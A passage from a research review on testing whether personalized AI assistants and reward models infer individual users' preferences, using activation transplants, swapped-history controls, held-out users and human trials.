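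5. See whether the recommendation now suits the donor, then continue the conversation and see whether the assistant updates from the donor's belief.

The table shows each strategy's predictions for a donor who took the train on 75 of 100 trips and a recipient who took it on 20 of 100. The recogniser's only candidate rates are 0.9 and 0.3. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the assistant's belief about the donor, after the first four trips (three by train) and after all 100.

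| | Population average | Recogniser | Individual inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a probe reads for the donor | 0.74 if the trip counts are in memory | 0.90, or 0.74 if the trip counts are in memory | 0.74 |
| Uncertainty after 4 trips, then 100 | No belief about the donor | 0.24, then 0.00 | 0.15, then 0.04 |
| Prediction for the recipient before the transplant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Prediction after the transplant | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

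Reading the right rate proves little, because any of the three assistants might have the donor's trip counts in memory. The transplant distinguishes them by how they use the donor's state. Continuing the conversation also tests whether uncertainty affects how much the prediction changes. One new flight should lower the prediction from 0.67 to 0.60 if the donor has taken only four trips, but by less than 0.01 if the donor has taken 100.

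With 1,000 training users instead of two, the recogniser would also predict close to 0.74, so the donor should have a combination of preferences that no training persona had. For example, the donor could prefer brief replies and an early bedtime when every training persona who preferred brief replies stayed up late. If the recipient starts getting midnight reminders after the transplant, the assistant has passed on the matched persona's habits rather than the donor's preferences.

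The transplant is harder in a transformer than in a recurrent network. A recurrent network retains information about earlier messages only in its memory, so replacing that memory replaces the history. A transformer can still attend to the recipient's earlier messages, which can undo the change. Li and colleagues note that an effective intervention may have to alter several layers. Researchers would probably also need to replace the stored activations for all the earlier messages.

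Researchers can also move too much. If they replace everything, the output must follow the donor because nothing of the recipient remains, and the test shows little more than swapping the two histories in the input would. They should therefore move only the part that the probe identifies as the belief, and compare the result with moving a random part of the same size.

Existing studies have run parts of this test. Mikulik and colleagues implanted translated Bayesian states into their networks, setting the rest of the memory to its average values. Holmov and colleagues carried a belief from one conversation into a copy of the model that never saw that conversation, although they trained the insertion to have that effect. The insertion's success shows that the 128 numbers contain enough information, but the model may not normally read its beliefs from them. *What Survives When Activation Steering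 Is Used as Memory* (2026) stores the change in activations caused by a user's statement, such as "I can't stand jazz", and replays it in a later conversation without the text. None of these studies runs the whole test with users whose combinations of preferences are new to the assistant.

### Testing what a network learns easily

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an inductive-bias probe. They train a network a little further on a small new task and examine how it generalises, rather than looking at its activations. If the network organises its inputs by some underlying state, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on that state.

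The simplest version assigns each state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network on a few examples. Vafa and colleagues repeat this many times with different labels and measure how well the network respects and distinguishes state on new inputs. A network *respects* state if it gives inputs with the same state the same label. It *distinguishes* state if it doesn't consistently give inputs with different states the same label. Both measures are necessary because a network that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states at all.

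Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict gravitational forces. Its predicted forces followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The transformer had learned to predict orbits without organising them by the masses, distances and velocities that determine the forces.

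Networks trained on the board game Othello also did poorly. Their top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time or more, but they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. As with Mikulik and colleagues' state mismatch, the scores would be easy to misread without the untrained network for comparison. The networks with better scores also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

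An assistant could likewise merge travellers with train rates of 0.9 and 0.6, because the best suggestion is the same for both. To check for this, researchers could label travellers by whether their rate is above 0.75, train the assistant on a few labelled histories and test it on others. An assistant that infers train rates should learn the rule quickly and apply it to rates between those in the examples. If it struggles, it may have learned only which suggestion to make.

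However, failure would not be conclusive. Further training changes the network, so this method measures what the network learns easily rather than what it already represented. A network might contain a good belief in a form that training on a few examples cannot reveal.

### Why look inside at all?

A traveller who gets the right ticket has no reason to care how the assistant chose it. Individual inference is a claim about behaviour: the assistant stays accurate for preferences absent from training. Developers could test that directly. Claims about the assistant's beliefs may also be claims about behaviour. Holmov and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a belief as something we attribute to a system because doing so explains and predicts what it does.

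Li and colleagues reply with the example of a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board by looking up the moves in a table. Its predictions are perfect, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They point out that arguments about mechanism are often really about whether good performance will extend beyond the cases tested, which for an assistant means to users nobody thought to simulate.

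That reply is right about why mechanism matters, although Kuo and colleagues' agents give it only weak support. The agents with better beliefs coped better with a change, but in the tiger game they had also scored higher in training. Internal evidence also can't replace tests on new users. We have reason to trust a probe or a transplant only if its results predict how assistants behave with unfamiliar people, and so far researchers have checked this mainly in small artificial tasks. Even a perfect belief in an assistant's activations doesn't help held-out users if the assistant still serves them badly. The version of Gemma that learned to state users' preferences well, for example, still often recommended the wrong flight.

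Internal evidence is most useful when preferences have too many parts for developers to test every combination. If a transplant shows that an assistant stores "brief replies" and "late hours" as a single feature, developers know to test the assistant on people who want one without the other.

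## Offline tests: unseen users and swapped histories

Offline tests are an inexpensive way to test an assistant on new users because they use choices people have already made, so developers don't have to recruit anyone. Developers show the assistant a person's earlier choices and score its predictions of the later ones. A good score alone doesn't show that the assistant inferred that person's preferences, so developers can repeat the test with the person's history removed or replaced and compare the scores.

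### Somebody else's history

To test personalization, researchers often use a wrong-user control, giving a system another person's history and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that most of the fall can have other causes, so a large fall doesn't by itself show that the system has learned about its user.

The experiment used a news task from LaMP, a set of personalization tests built from real people's records. Each of the 323 users has six earlier articles, and the task is to sort a new article into one of 15 categories. A small trained network compresses the six articles into eight vectors, which a language model with fixed weights reads along with the new article. The table shows how accuracy changed with the history the language model received.

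| History | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| A composite matched on labels and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None, with the same model | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

A random user usually writes about different subjects, so that swap changes the topic as well as the person. For the similar-user control, Romanova and colleagues paired people whose articles resembled each other, which removed almost two thirds of the loss. For the composite, they replaced each of the user's six articles with one from the same category by someone else, nearly always using six different people. As a set, the replacements resembled the user's own articles as closely as possible, and the model lost only 0.9 points.

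Topics explain much of the difference. When the model received only the six category labels, without any text, the gap between using a user's own labels and using a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap.

The last two rows of the table are different estimates of how much a history helps. Hiding the history from a model that has always had one lowers performance by 4.8 points, partly because the model has never practised without it. A model trained without histories from the start is only 2.3 points behind, so that is the better estimate. Giving the model a random user's history lowers performance by 10.1 points, leaving it 7.9 points behind the model trained without histories. Most of that loss therefore comes from the misleading history rather than from losing the helpful one.

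However, the composite control is very strict because it copies the user's own mix of categories, which may be all that distinguishes one user from another in this task. If so, even a perfect system would lose nothing from the swap, just as swapping the histories of two travellers who each took the train on one of five trips should change no predictions. The small loss shows that the model learned little about its users beyond their topics, but a user's topics can themselves be a preference.

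A better match would keep the subject the same and let the choices differ. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, do this for single records. Each record has a context, such as a film's description, and an action, such as the tag the user gave it. They look for records by other people with a similar context, length and relevance to the current request, without looking at the action. A record then counts as personal to the extent that

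(gain from the user's record) − (average gain from the matched records)

is positive, where a gain is the improvement in the model's predictions and harmful records count as zero. Liu and colleagues use this measure to train a system that decides which parts of a history to include. Other checks match less. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, the replacement history has the same length as the real one but can be about anything, so a loss of accuracy could again come from the change of subject.

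### Users the model has never met

Most of the news users also appeared in the model's training data. To test the models on new users, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 people in half, trained models on each half and tested every model on both. The table shows how many points better the models did with a user's own history than with each alternative, with 95% intervals.

| Alternative | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
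|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite matched on labels and text | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| History hidden | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, swapping in a random person's history still lowers scores by almost eight points, but the models do not do clearly better with the right person's history than with a similar person's. A developer who ran only the random swap would conclude that the system personalizes well for new users.

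The interval from −1.1 to 2.2, about 1.65 points either way, is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. If its width shrinks with the square root of the number of users, narrowing it to half a point either way would take (1.65 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 11 times as many users, or about 3,500. Even then, the interval around an estimate of 0.65 would only just exclude zero. More test users would also not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs.

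Romanova and colleagues did not train a model without histories on these half-sized groups. In the main experiment, such a model did 2.6 points better than one whose history was hidden at test time. If the same were true here, the 0.8-point benefit of reading a new user's history, shown in the last row, would disappear.

The larger advantage for familiar users may come from the models recognizing them. In another experiment, the researchers trained models with each user's history always replaced by that of the same similar user. These models reached 78.9%, close to the 79.4% reached with the right histories. Because the wrong history always accompanied the same person, the models could have used it to identify that person. They may also have learned something from the similar user's topics, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

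These results are a weak guide to assistants trained on simulated users. They come from real people's records, each user has only six articles, and the task is largely about topics. Each model also trained on only about 160 people, whereas networks in the regression experiments reliably inferred new users' preferences only after training on thousands. A developer who can simulate 30,000 users might get a different result.

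### Personalized reward models

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* distinguishes two ways a personalized reward model can generalise: to new choices by people who supplied training data, and to unseen users, who supplied none. The paper also points out that the original tests of VPL, which gives each user a latent code, covered only the first.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both in *One Adapts to Any*. Their model scores each response with a weighted sum of two scoring functions that all users share, with separate weights for each user. As in meta-RL, training treats each user as a separate task. The goal is to find starting weights that need only a small adjustment from a few of a user's choices to predict that user's other choices. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries compare chatbot responses, and held out half of its 1,287 users.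 The models behind these results are all built on the same pretrained reward model.

| Reward model | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unchanged | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| One model for everyone, trained on PRISM | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| Cai and colleagues' model | 64.8% | 64.9% |

For unseen users, Cai and colleagues' model is 5.4 points better than the pretrained one. A single reward model for everyone achieves 4.7 of those points without any information about the individual. This leaves 0.7 points for personalization, and some of that could come from learning shared tastes better. With a newer pretrained model, their method reached 65.2%, but they don't report how well a single reward model does with that same pretrained model.

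The model does as well on unseen users as on familiar ones. The single reward model does too, because it ignores who the user is and so shouldn't do worse on unseen users. Equal scores suggest inference only if the system also clearly beats a model without histories.

Cai and colleagues' results were slightly better on a second dataset, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 choices from each new user, their model beat the single reward model by about 1.2 points. Their model's accuracy on new users also rose as it received more of their choices. Giving it another person's choices would show how much of the rise depended on whose choices they were.

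Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated shared and individual tastes directly. Their model gives user u the weights

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is that user's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero turns it into a single reward model. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a further test, the researchers fitted the shared part to 140 people and then learned only δ_u for 60 new ones. With five choices per person, personalizing made predictions 1.2 points worse. Even with 50 choices, it never beat the shared weights, which were already 2.9 points better than the pretrained model for people it had never seen.

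Eldagla and colleagues checked their method on data where they knew individual tastes existed, because a method that couldn't detect such tastes would give the same result. They created 60 simulated users who often disagreed about the same responses. One shared set of weights predicted 52% of these users' choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. They also planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, and the method detected them. It could still have missed real preferences that are weaker or take another form. Too little data is a less likely explanation for the Community Alignment result, because personalization didn't improve predictions even for people with 250 or more comparisons.

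Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalizing reward models. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from punctuation alone. Correcting the error lowered accuracy on held-out choices from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Testing on unseen users would not have revealed the error, because the extra punctuation was in every user's data. Giving the model another person's history would have revealed it, since accuracy would hardly have changed.

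Shared tastes can be enough for a fairly high score even on a benchmark designed to measure personal tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models that are not given the user's profile score up to about 75%.

The clearest success with unseen users comes from simulation. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested its model on 500 held-out simulated users who each like or dislike 13 features of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. If half the users like each feature, every comparison splits the population evenly, so no single reward model can be right more than half the time on average, and shared tastes can't explain a good score. The personalized model did almost equally well however much its users disagreed, provided it could use at least 32 learned features.

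When each new user supplied ten choices, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same ten choices in their prompts and did no better than chance. Training an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices and then adjusting only its last layer for each user did not improve its predictions over leaving that layer unchanged. This suggests that a model trained on pooled choices loses the information needed to tell users apart, and that a few choices from a new user can't restore it.

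This is good evidence that a model can infer new combinations of familiar likes and dislikes. The users are unusually simple, though, because each one's choices are determined entirely by the sum of 13 likes and dislikes. The test users also came from the same distribution as the training users, so the test did not hold out any region of preferences from training.

### A thousand new users

*MoF* (Park, 2026) reports success on a larger group of real people. Park trained a system on 100 people and tested it on 1,000 others. The system has seven shared scoring networks, and a router selects three of them based on the user's history. Their scores determine which past records a language model is given and which of its candidate answers the user receives. The system needs no further training for a new user.

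| Task | Language model alone | With four retrieved records | MoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 39.1% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error) | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.354 |

With so many users, the lead in film tagging is too large to be luck. But MoF was trained on 100 people's records, while neither alternative was trained on these tasks at all. MoF could have learned how people in general tag films or rate products, which would help with any new user. Park did not compare MoF with an equally trained system that had no histories, or test MoF with swapped histories.

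A smaller experiment tested the router, which chooses scoring networks to suit each user. With 50 test users in each of three runs, removing the router lowered film-tagging accuracy from 62.7% to 60.0%. The language model alone scored 42.0%, so the router accounts for a small part of the improvement. All three figures are multiples of 1/150, which suggests one question per user. If so, the router added four correct answers out of 150. Personalization as a whole could contribute more, because the version without a router still received the user's past records.

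Romanova and colleagues ran a small trial on the same film-tagging task with unseen users. Their system scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Having a history helped, but whose history it was made almost no difference. On LaMP's product ratings and news headlines, a random user's history also did about as well as the user's own. Their system differs from MoF and the trial used a single training run, so MoF may have learned more about individuals. Repeating the 1,000-user test with swapped histories would show whether it did.

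### A full test of individual inference

None of these studies makes all the comparisons needed to distinguish inference from averaging and recognition. Developers who train on simulated users can more easily make them, because they know every user's θ and can create as many users as they need. A full test has five parts.

**Leaving out users at random is not enough**, as with the 624 travellers. Developers should also exclude from training everyone with a certain combination of preferences, such as people who want cheap hotels but expensive flights. The training users should still include some people who want cheap hotels and others who want expensive flights. Otherwise, failure could mean only that the assistant has never encountered one of the preferences.

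**Compare with four other predictors.** Each gives the assistant's score a different meaning.

- The best model trained without histories shows how far shared tastes go. It should have the same training data and as much tuning as the assistant.
- The average for the user's group, such as people of the same age, shows how far types go.
- The training user who best fits the newcomer's history serves as a deliberate recogniser.
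- A model told θ shows the best possible score.

An assistant that infers preferences should beat the first three in the held-out region and approach the fourth as the history grows. Nobody knows θ for real people, but researchers can estimate the limit on prediction accuracy by asking people to make some of the same choices twice, since no assistant can reliably predict choices that people make differently the second time.

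**Tests should plot accuracy against the length of the history.** An average over all rounds can hide whether an assistant is learning, as the flight-booking experiments showed. The plot should include a second curve for other people's histories. If both curves rise equally, the assistant is learning about the task or the topic rather than the person.

**Developers should report separate scores for people who disagree with the majority.** These people can benefit most from inference, as the travellers who mostly fly did. Developers should identify them from their θ or from choices not used in the test, because picking the users with the worst scores exaggerates the problem. Cai and colleagues report 38% accuracy on the worst tenth of PRISM users, which is below chance. But if a model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and was tested on 15 choices per person,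 its accuracy on the worst tenth would still average about 43% through bad luck.

The same problem affects claims about who benefits. In Romanova and colleagues' news task, a tenth of the users accounted for half of the total effect of the random swap. But each person had only about five test articles, so chance would produce about the same pattern even if the swap affected everyone equally.

The swapped histories should contain the same options but different choices. Developers can easily create such histories with simulated users by offering two users the same options and recording what each one picks. Kim and Kim used reversed histories, which are an extreme case. Smaller differences are more informative, because even a crude recogniser would detect a user with the opposite tastes.

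The table applies these tests to the train-or-plane users. The recogniser can again recognise only rates of 90% and 30%, so every rate in between is held out. Each user's true rate equals their share of train trips so far.

| Test | Population average | Recogniser | Individual inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar user, 30 trains in 100 trips: correct suggestions | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| New user, 60 in 100: correct suggestions | 60% | 40% | 60% |
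| New user, 45 in 100: correct suggestions | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| The 45% user: predicted chance of the train after 20 trips, then after 100 | 0.60, then 0.60 | 0.30, then 0.30 | 0.48, then 0.46 |
| The 45% user: extra log loss per trip, compared with a model told the rate | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits | Under 0.001 bits |
| The 45% user with the history of someone who took 90 in 100: change in prediction | None | +0.60 | +0.43 |
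| The 45% user with the history of someone who took 60 in 100: change in prediction | None | None | +0.14 |
| The 45% user with the history of someone else who took 45 in 100: change in prediction | None | None | None |

Testing on the new user who takes the train on 60% of trips exposes the recogniser but not the average strategy. The user who takes it on 45% of trips exposes only the average strategy, because the recogniser suggests the plane and is right as often as any assistant could be. The recogniser's stated probability is still far off, so developers should score the assistant's probabilities as well as its suggestions.

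Swapping histories with a very different traveller changes the predictions of both the recogniser and the assistant that infers preferences, while swapping with an identical traveller changes nothing. Only the swap between the 45% and 60% travellers distinguishes inference from both alternatives. The recogniser matches both travellers to the same training user, so swapping their histories doesn't change its predictions.

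## Trials with real people

Trials with real people test whether training with simulated users carries over to live conversations. Offline tests can't show how someone would react to the assistant. In a live conversation, a poor reply changes what the person writes next, and that reaction may never have come up in the assistant's training. To test whether the assistant has inferred individual preferences, a trial also needs the right comparison groups.

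### The same training with different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a small language model as assistants and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. Each simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models, which could see the goal, then scored how helpful the assistant had been, and reinforcement learning raised that score.

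One simulator was an ordinary chat model instructed to play a user, the most common method. For another, Suh and colleagues trained the same model further to predict what real people wrote in about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

They then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. At every turn, the participant saw a reply from each assistant, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there.

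| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained version.

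### Why cooperative users teach so little

Suh and colleagues attribute this failure to how the simulated users behave. A chat model playing a user tends to be predictable and cooperative and to write well-organised messages, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with cooperative users therefore encounters a small part of what real users do, and it can fail on the rest, much as an amortized network can fail on histories its simulator never produced.

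Assistants' scores fell in later turns when they talked to the fitted simulator, but stayed about level when the same assistants talked to a role-playing user. With the fitted simulator, the scores of an assistant trained with role-play fell faster.

The role-playing simulators varied in realism. One started each conversation with a real person's first message, and another added a randomly chosen persona. The table shows how the assistants trained with them did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements. The last column gives their scores out of 100 with a simulator that was fitted to later WildChat conversations and not used to train any of them.

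| Practice | Checklist items met | Score with the unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 61.5% | 82.8 |
| Single replies in real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 80.9 |

Training with personas added little when a real person wrote the first message. In direct comparisons on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51% of the time, which is within the margin of error.

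Using a more capable model to play the user didn't clearly help either. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the checklist score only from 57.7% to 59.2%, and the difference in direct comparisons was not significant. Enlarging the fitted simulator by about the same amount significantly raised the score, from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, while a larger fitted model imitates real users more closely.

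The assistant trained with the fitted simulator probably had an advantage on the unfamiliar simulator, because both simulators learned from users of the same website. But that assistant also did at least as well as the others with each of the role-playing users, none of which were used in its training.

### Better manners or better guesses?

A win rate of 58% shows that training with simulated users can carry over to real people, but not that the assistant inferred what each person wanted. If most people like warm, detailed and well-organised replies, an assistant that writes this way for everyone will win most comparisons. Participants who preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator often cited its general writing style. One called its writing "more personal and natural" and the alternative "generic and repetitive".

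The training also gave the assistant little reason to treat people differently. The scoring models were given each user's goal, so the assistant could earn a higher score by working it out, but they scored every conversation by the same standards of relevance, usefulness and clarity. The personas described ways of talking, such as being impatient or making typing errors, rather than tastes. The same reply would usually have scored well for two users who had the same goal but different tastes in writing.

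The assistant in the last row of the table never practised with a simulated user, yet it met about as many checklist items as the best of the others. This also suggests that much of the improvement didn't depend on getting to know a user. WildBench favours this assistant's training method, because both involve writing a single reply to a real conversation. In full conversations with the unfamiliar simulator, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 1.9 points higher than this one. So practice in conversation taught it something extra, which could be individual inference or a general skill such as keeping track of earlier requests.

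The trial could have separated these explanations by giving some participants an assistant adapted to someone else. In the first session, participants would choose between pairs of drafts. In the second, they would compare two sets of replies from the same assistant, one written after it was given their own choices and the other after it was given another person's choices between the same drafts. Sharing only the choices avoids revealing private facts or confusing participants with details of a stranger's life. The table shows invented win rates for two assistants that would look identical in a trial without this comparison.

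| Comparison | Better manner only | Individual inference as well |
|---|---|---|
| Own choices, against untrained | 58% | 58% |
| Someone else's choices, against untrained | 58% | 52% |
| Own choices, against someone else's | 50% | 56% |

A further arm in which the assistant saw no choices would show whether the right history helps or the wrong one merely misleads.

Such a trial would need more people if the benefit of inference is small. Each of Suh and colleagues' comparisons had about 94 participants. With the same precision per person, the last comparison would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%.

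### A thousand personas, then 34 people

Xuan and colleagues measured the two stages of their assistant's learning separately, which gives a rough idea of how much individual adaptation adds. In the first stage, a small language model learned from about 100,000 examples produced with the 1,000 personas. In the second, the assistant adapted to one user without further training. Like UPSHIFT, it turned the user's feedback into a direction and added it to the model's activations. The direction ran from replies the user rejected, ignored or rated poorly towards the user's descriptions of what they wanted.

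Most of the improvement in simulation came from the first stage. The assistant correctly decided whether to speak or stay silent at 74% of moments, up from 15%, and simulated users' ratings of its interventions rose from 0.80 to 0.92 out of 1. Individual adaptation then improved the timing decisions by another 10 percentage points in kinds of activity that the first stage had not covered, with an interval from −0.4 to 20.4, and left the ratings unchanged. Adaptation may well help with timing, but the interval includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that it does.

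Most of the benefit of adding personas came between 10 and 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 slightly lowered both timing and ratings, perhaps because the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the assistant had already seen. This fits the idea that the first stage mainly teaches what people have in common, since 100 personas may be enough to show that.

The results also depended heavily on which language model played the users. The adapted assistant's timing decisions were right 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, which had helped generate the training data, but 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

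Thirty-four people then took part in two experiments. In the first, they read short illustrated stories about everyday situations and chose between replies from the "personalized" assistant and a non-personalized baseline. They preferred the "personalized" assistant's reply 62% of the time. But they had given the assistant no feedback beforehand, so it could not have adapted to them. This preference is evidence that people liked the assistant's general behaviour, such as asking before it acted.

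In the second experiment, participants responded to ten suggestions from an assistant that learned from their feedback, one that ignored it, or one that alternated between the two. The group whose assistant learned gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than the group whose assistant ignored feedback. Some people in the first group noticed that the assistant interrupted them less during focused work or wrote shorter messages after they asked for brevity. Each group had only about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive.

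People may also have given higher ratings because they saw the assistant respond to them, even if it hadn't understood their preferences. To test this, researchers could compare it with an assistant that adapts to another participant's feedback, which would change just as much but to suit someone else. If people rated both equally highly, the benefit would come from seeing the assistant change.

### Five days with and without personalization

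People's opinions of an assistant can also change simply because they keep using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Tailored to you* (2026). They randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, and participants talked with their chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot had summaries of the participant's earlier sessions, one had a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand, and the third had no personal information.

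In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more competent and useful. Between the first and fifth sessions, closeness rose by about 0.7 points for people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations and by about 0.6 points for people whose chatbot had no personalization. Chance could explain the difference, so these results don't show that memory made people feel closer.

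Participants rated both personalized chatbots as knowing much more about them, but didn't find the replies more appropriate. Personalization had other effects. For example, the number of personal details people shared rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them.

Even a difference from the control group may not come from knowledge about the user. After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people in the control group. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet. It did have instructions on how to personalize its replies, which the control chatbot lacked, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. A control chatbot with the same instructions and another person's summary would help separate the effect of trying to personalize from the effect of having the right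 information.

The chatbots in this trial got their information from summaries in their prompts, so the results don't show what training with simulated users would teach. Closeness and usefulness are also indirect measures of inference, since someone can feel close to an assistant that has misjudged them. In a more direct test, people would choose between options in private, and researchers would check whether the assistant gets better at predicting those choices.

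### Simulators with unspoken opinions

Simulated users have become more realistic since Suh and colleagues published their trial in May 2026. Two groups have trained simulators to model what users think of an assistant's reply as well as what they write next.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that writes a private evaluation, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5, before each message. It learned from WildChat conversations to which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had added guesses about what the users were thinking. Gemini classed 85% of the users' reactions as neutral, so their messages alone often gave little sign of whether they were satisfied.

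Naous and colleagues compared the simulator's ratings with those people gave in 909 other conversations. The correlation was 0.40 for the 12-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.30 for a chat model of the same size instructed to play a user. An assistant trained to raise the simulator's own ratings did as well on WildBench as one trained with a separate scoring model, using less than half the computation. They did not test these assistants with people.

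In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies. They also trained their simulator to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify a request. To show why difficulty matters, they had the same GPT-5.5 agent carry out customer-service tasks with different users. It succeeded 64% of the time with real people and 82% to 84% when leading chat models played the users. With simulators trained to play users, its success rate was within about 10 percentage points of that with real people.

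Agents that practised with MIMESIS also scored higher than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulators, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but all nine simulators were language models.

The main tests of both simulators measure average realism rather than individual differences. Naous and colleagues compare the simulated messages with statistics for the whole population of users. Their correlation with human ratings shows that the simulator can distinguish better conversations from worse ones, which it could do without modelling how strict each person is. Their simulator receives a goal and the conversation so far, but no description of the person. Phan and colleagues come closer to measuring individual differences by scoring how well a simulated user's persona matches a human reference. But GPT-5.5 scores 99.3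 out of 100 and MIMESIS 99.4, so the score hardly separates them.

A stricter test would use several conversations from each of many real people. Researchers would check whether the simulator predicted a person's later reactions better after reading that person's early conversations than after reading someone else's conversations. They could try this with existing data from WildChat, which includes hashed IP addresses. Suh and colleagues used these addresses to keep each user's conversations together when they split the data. If a simulator passed the test, training an assistant on its private ratings would reward the assistant for learning what each user wants.
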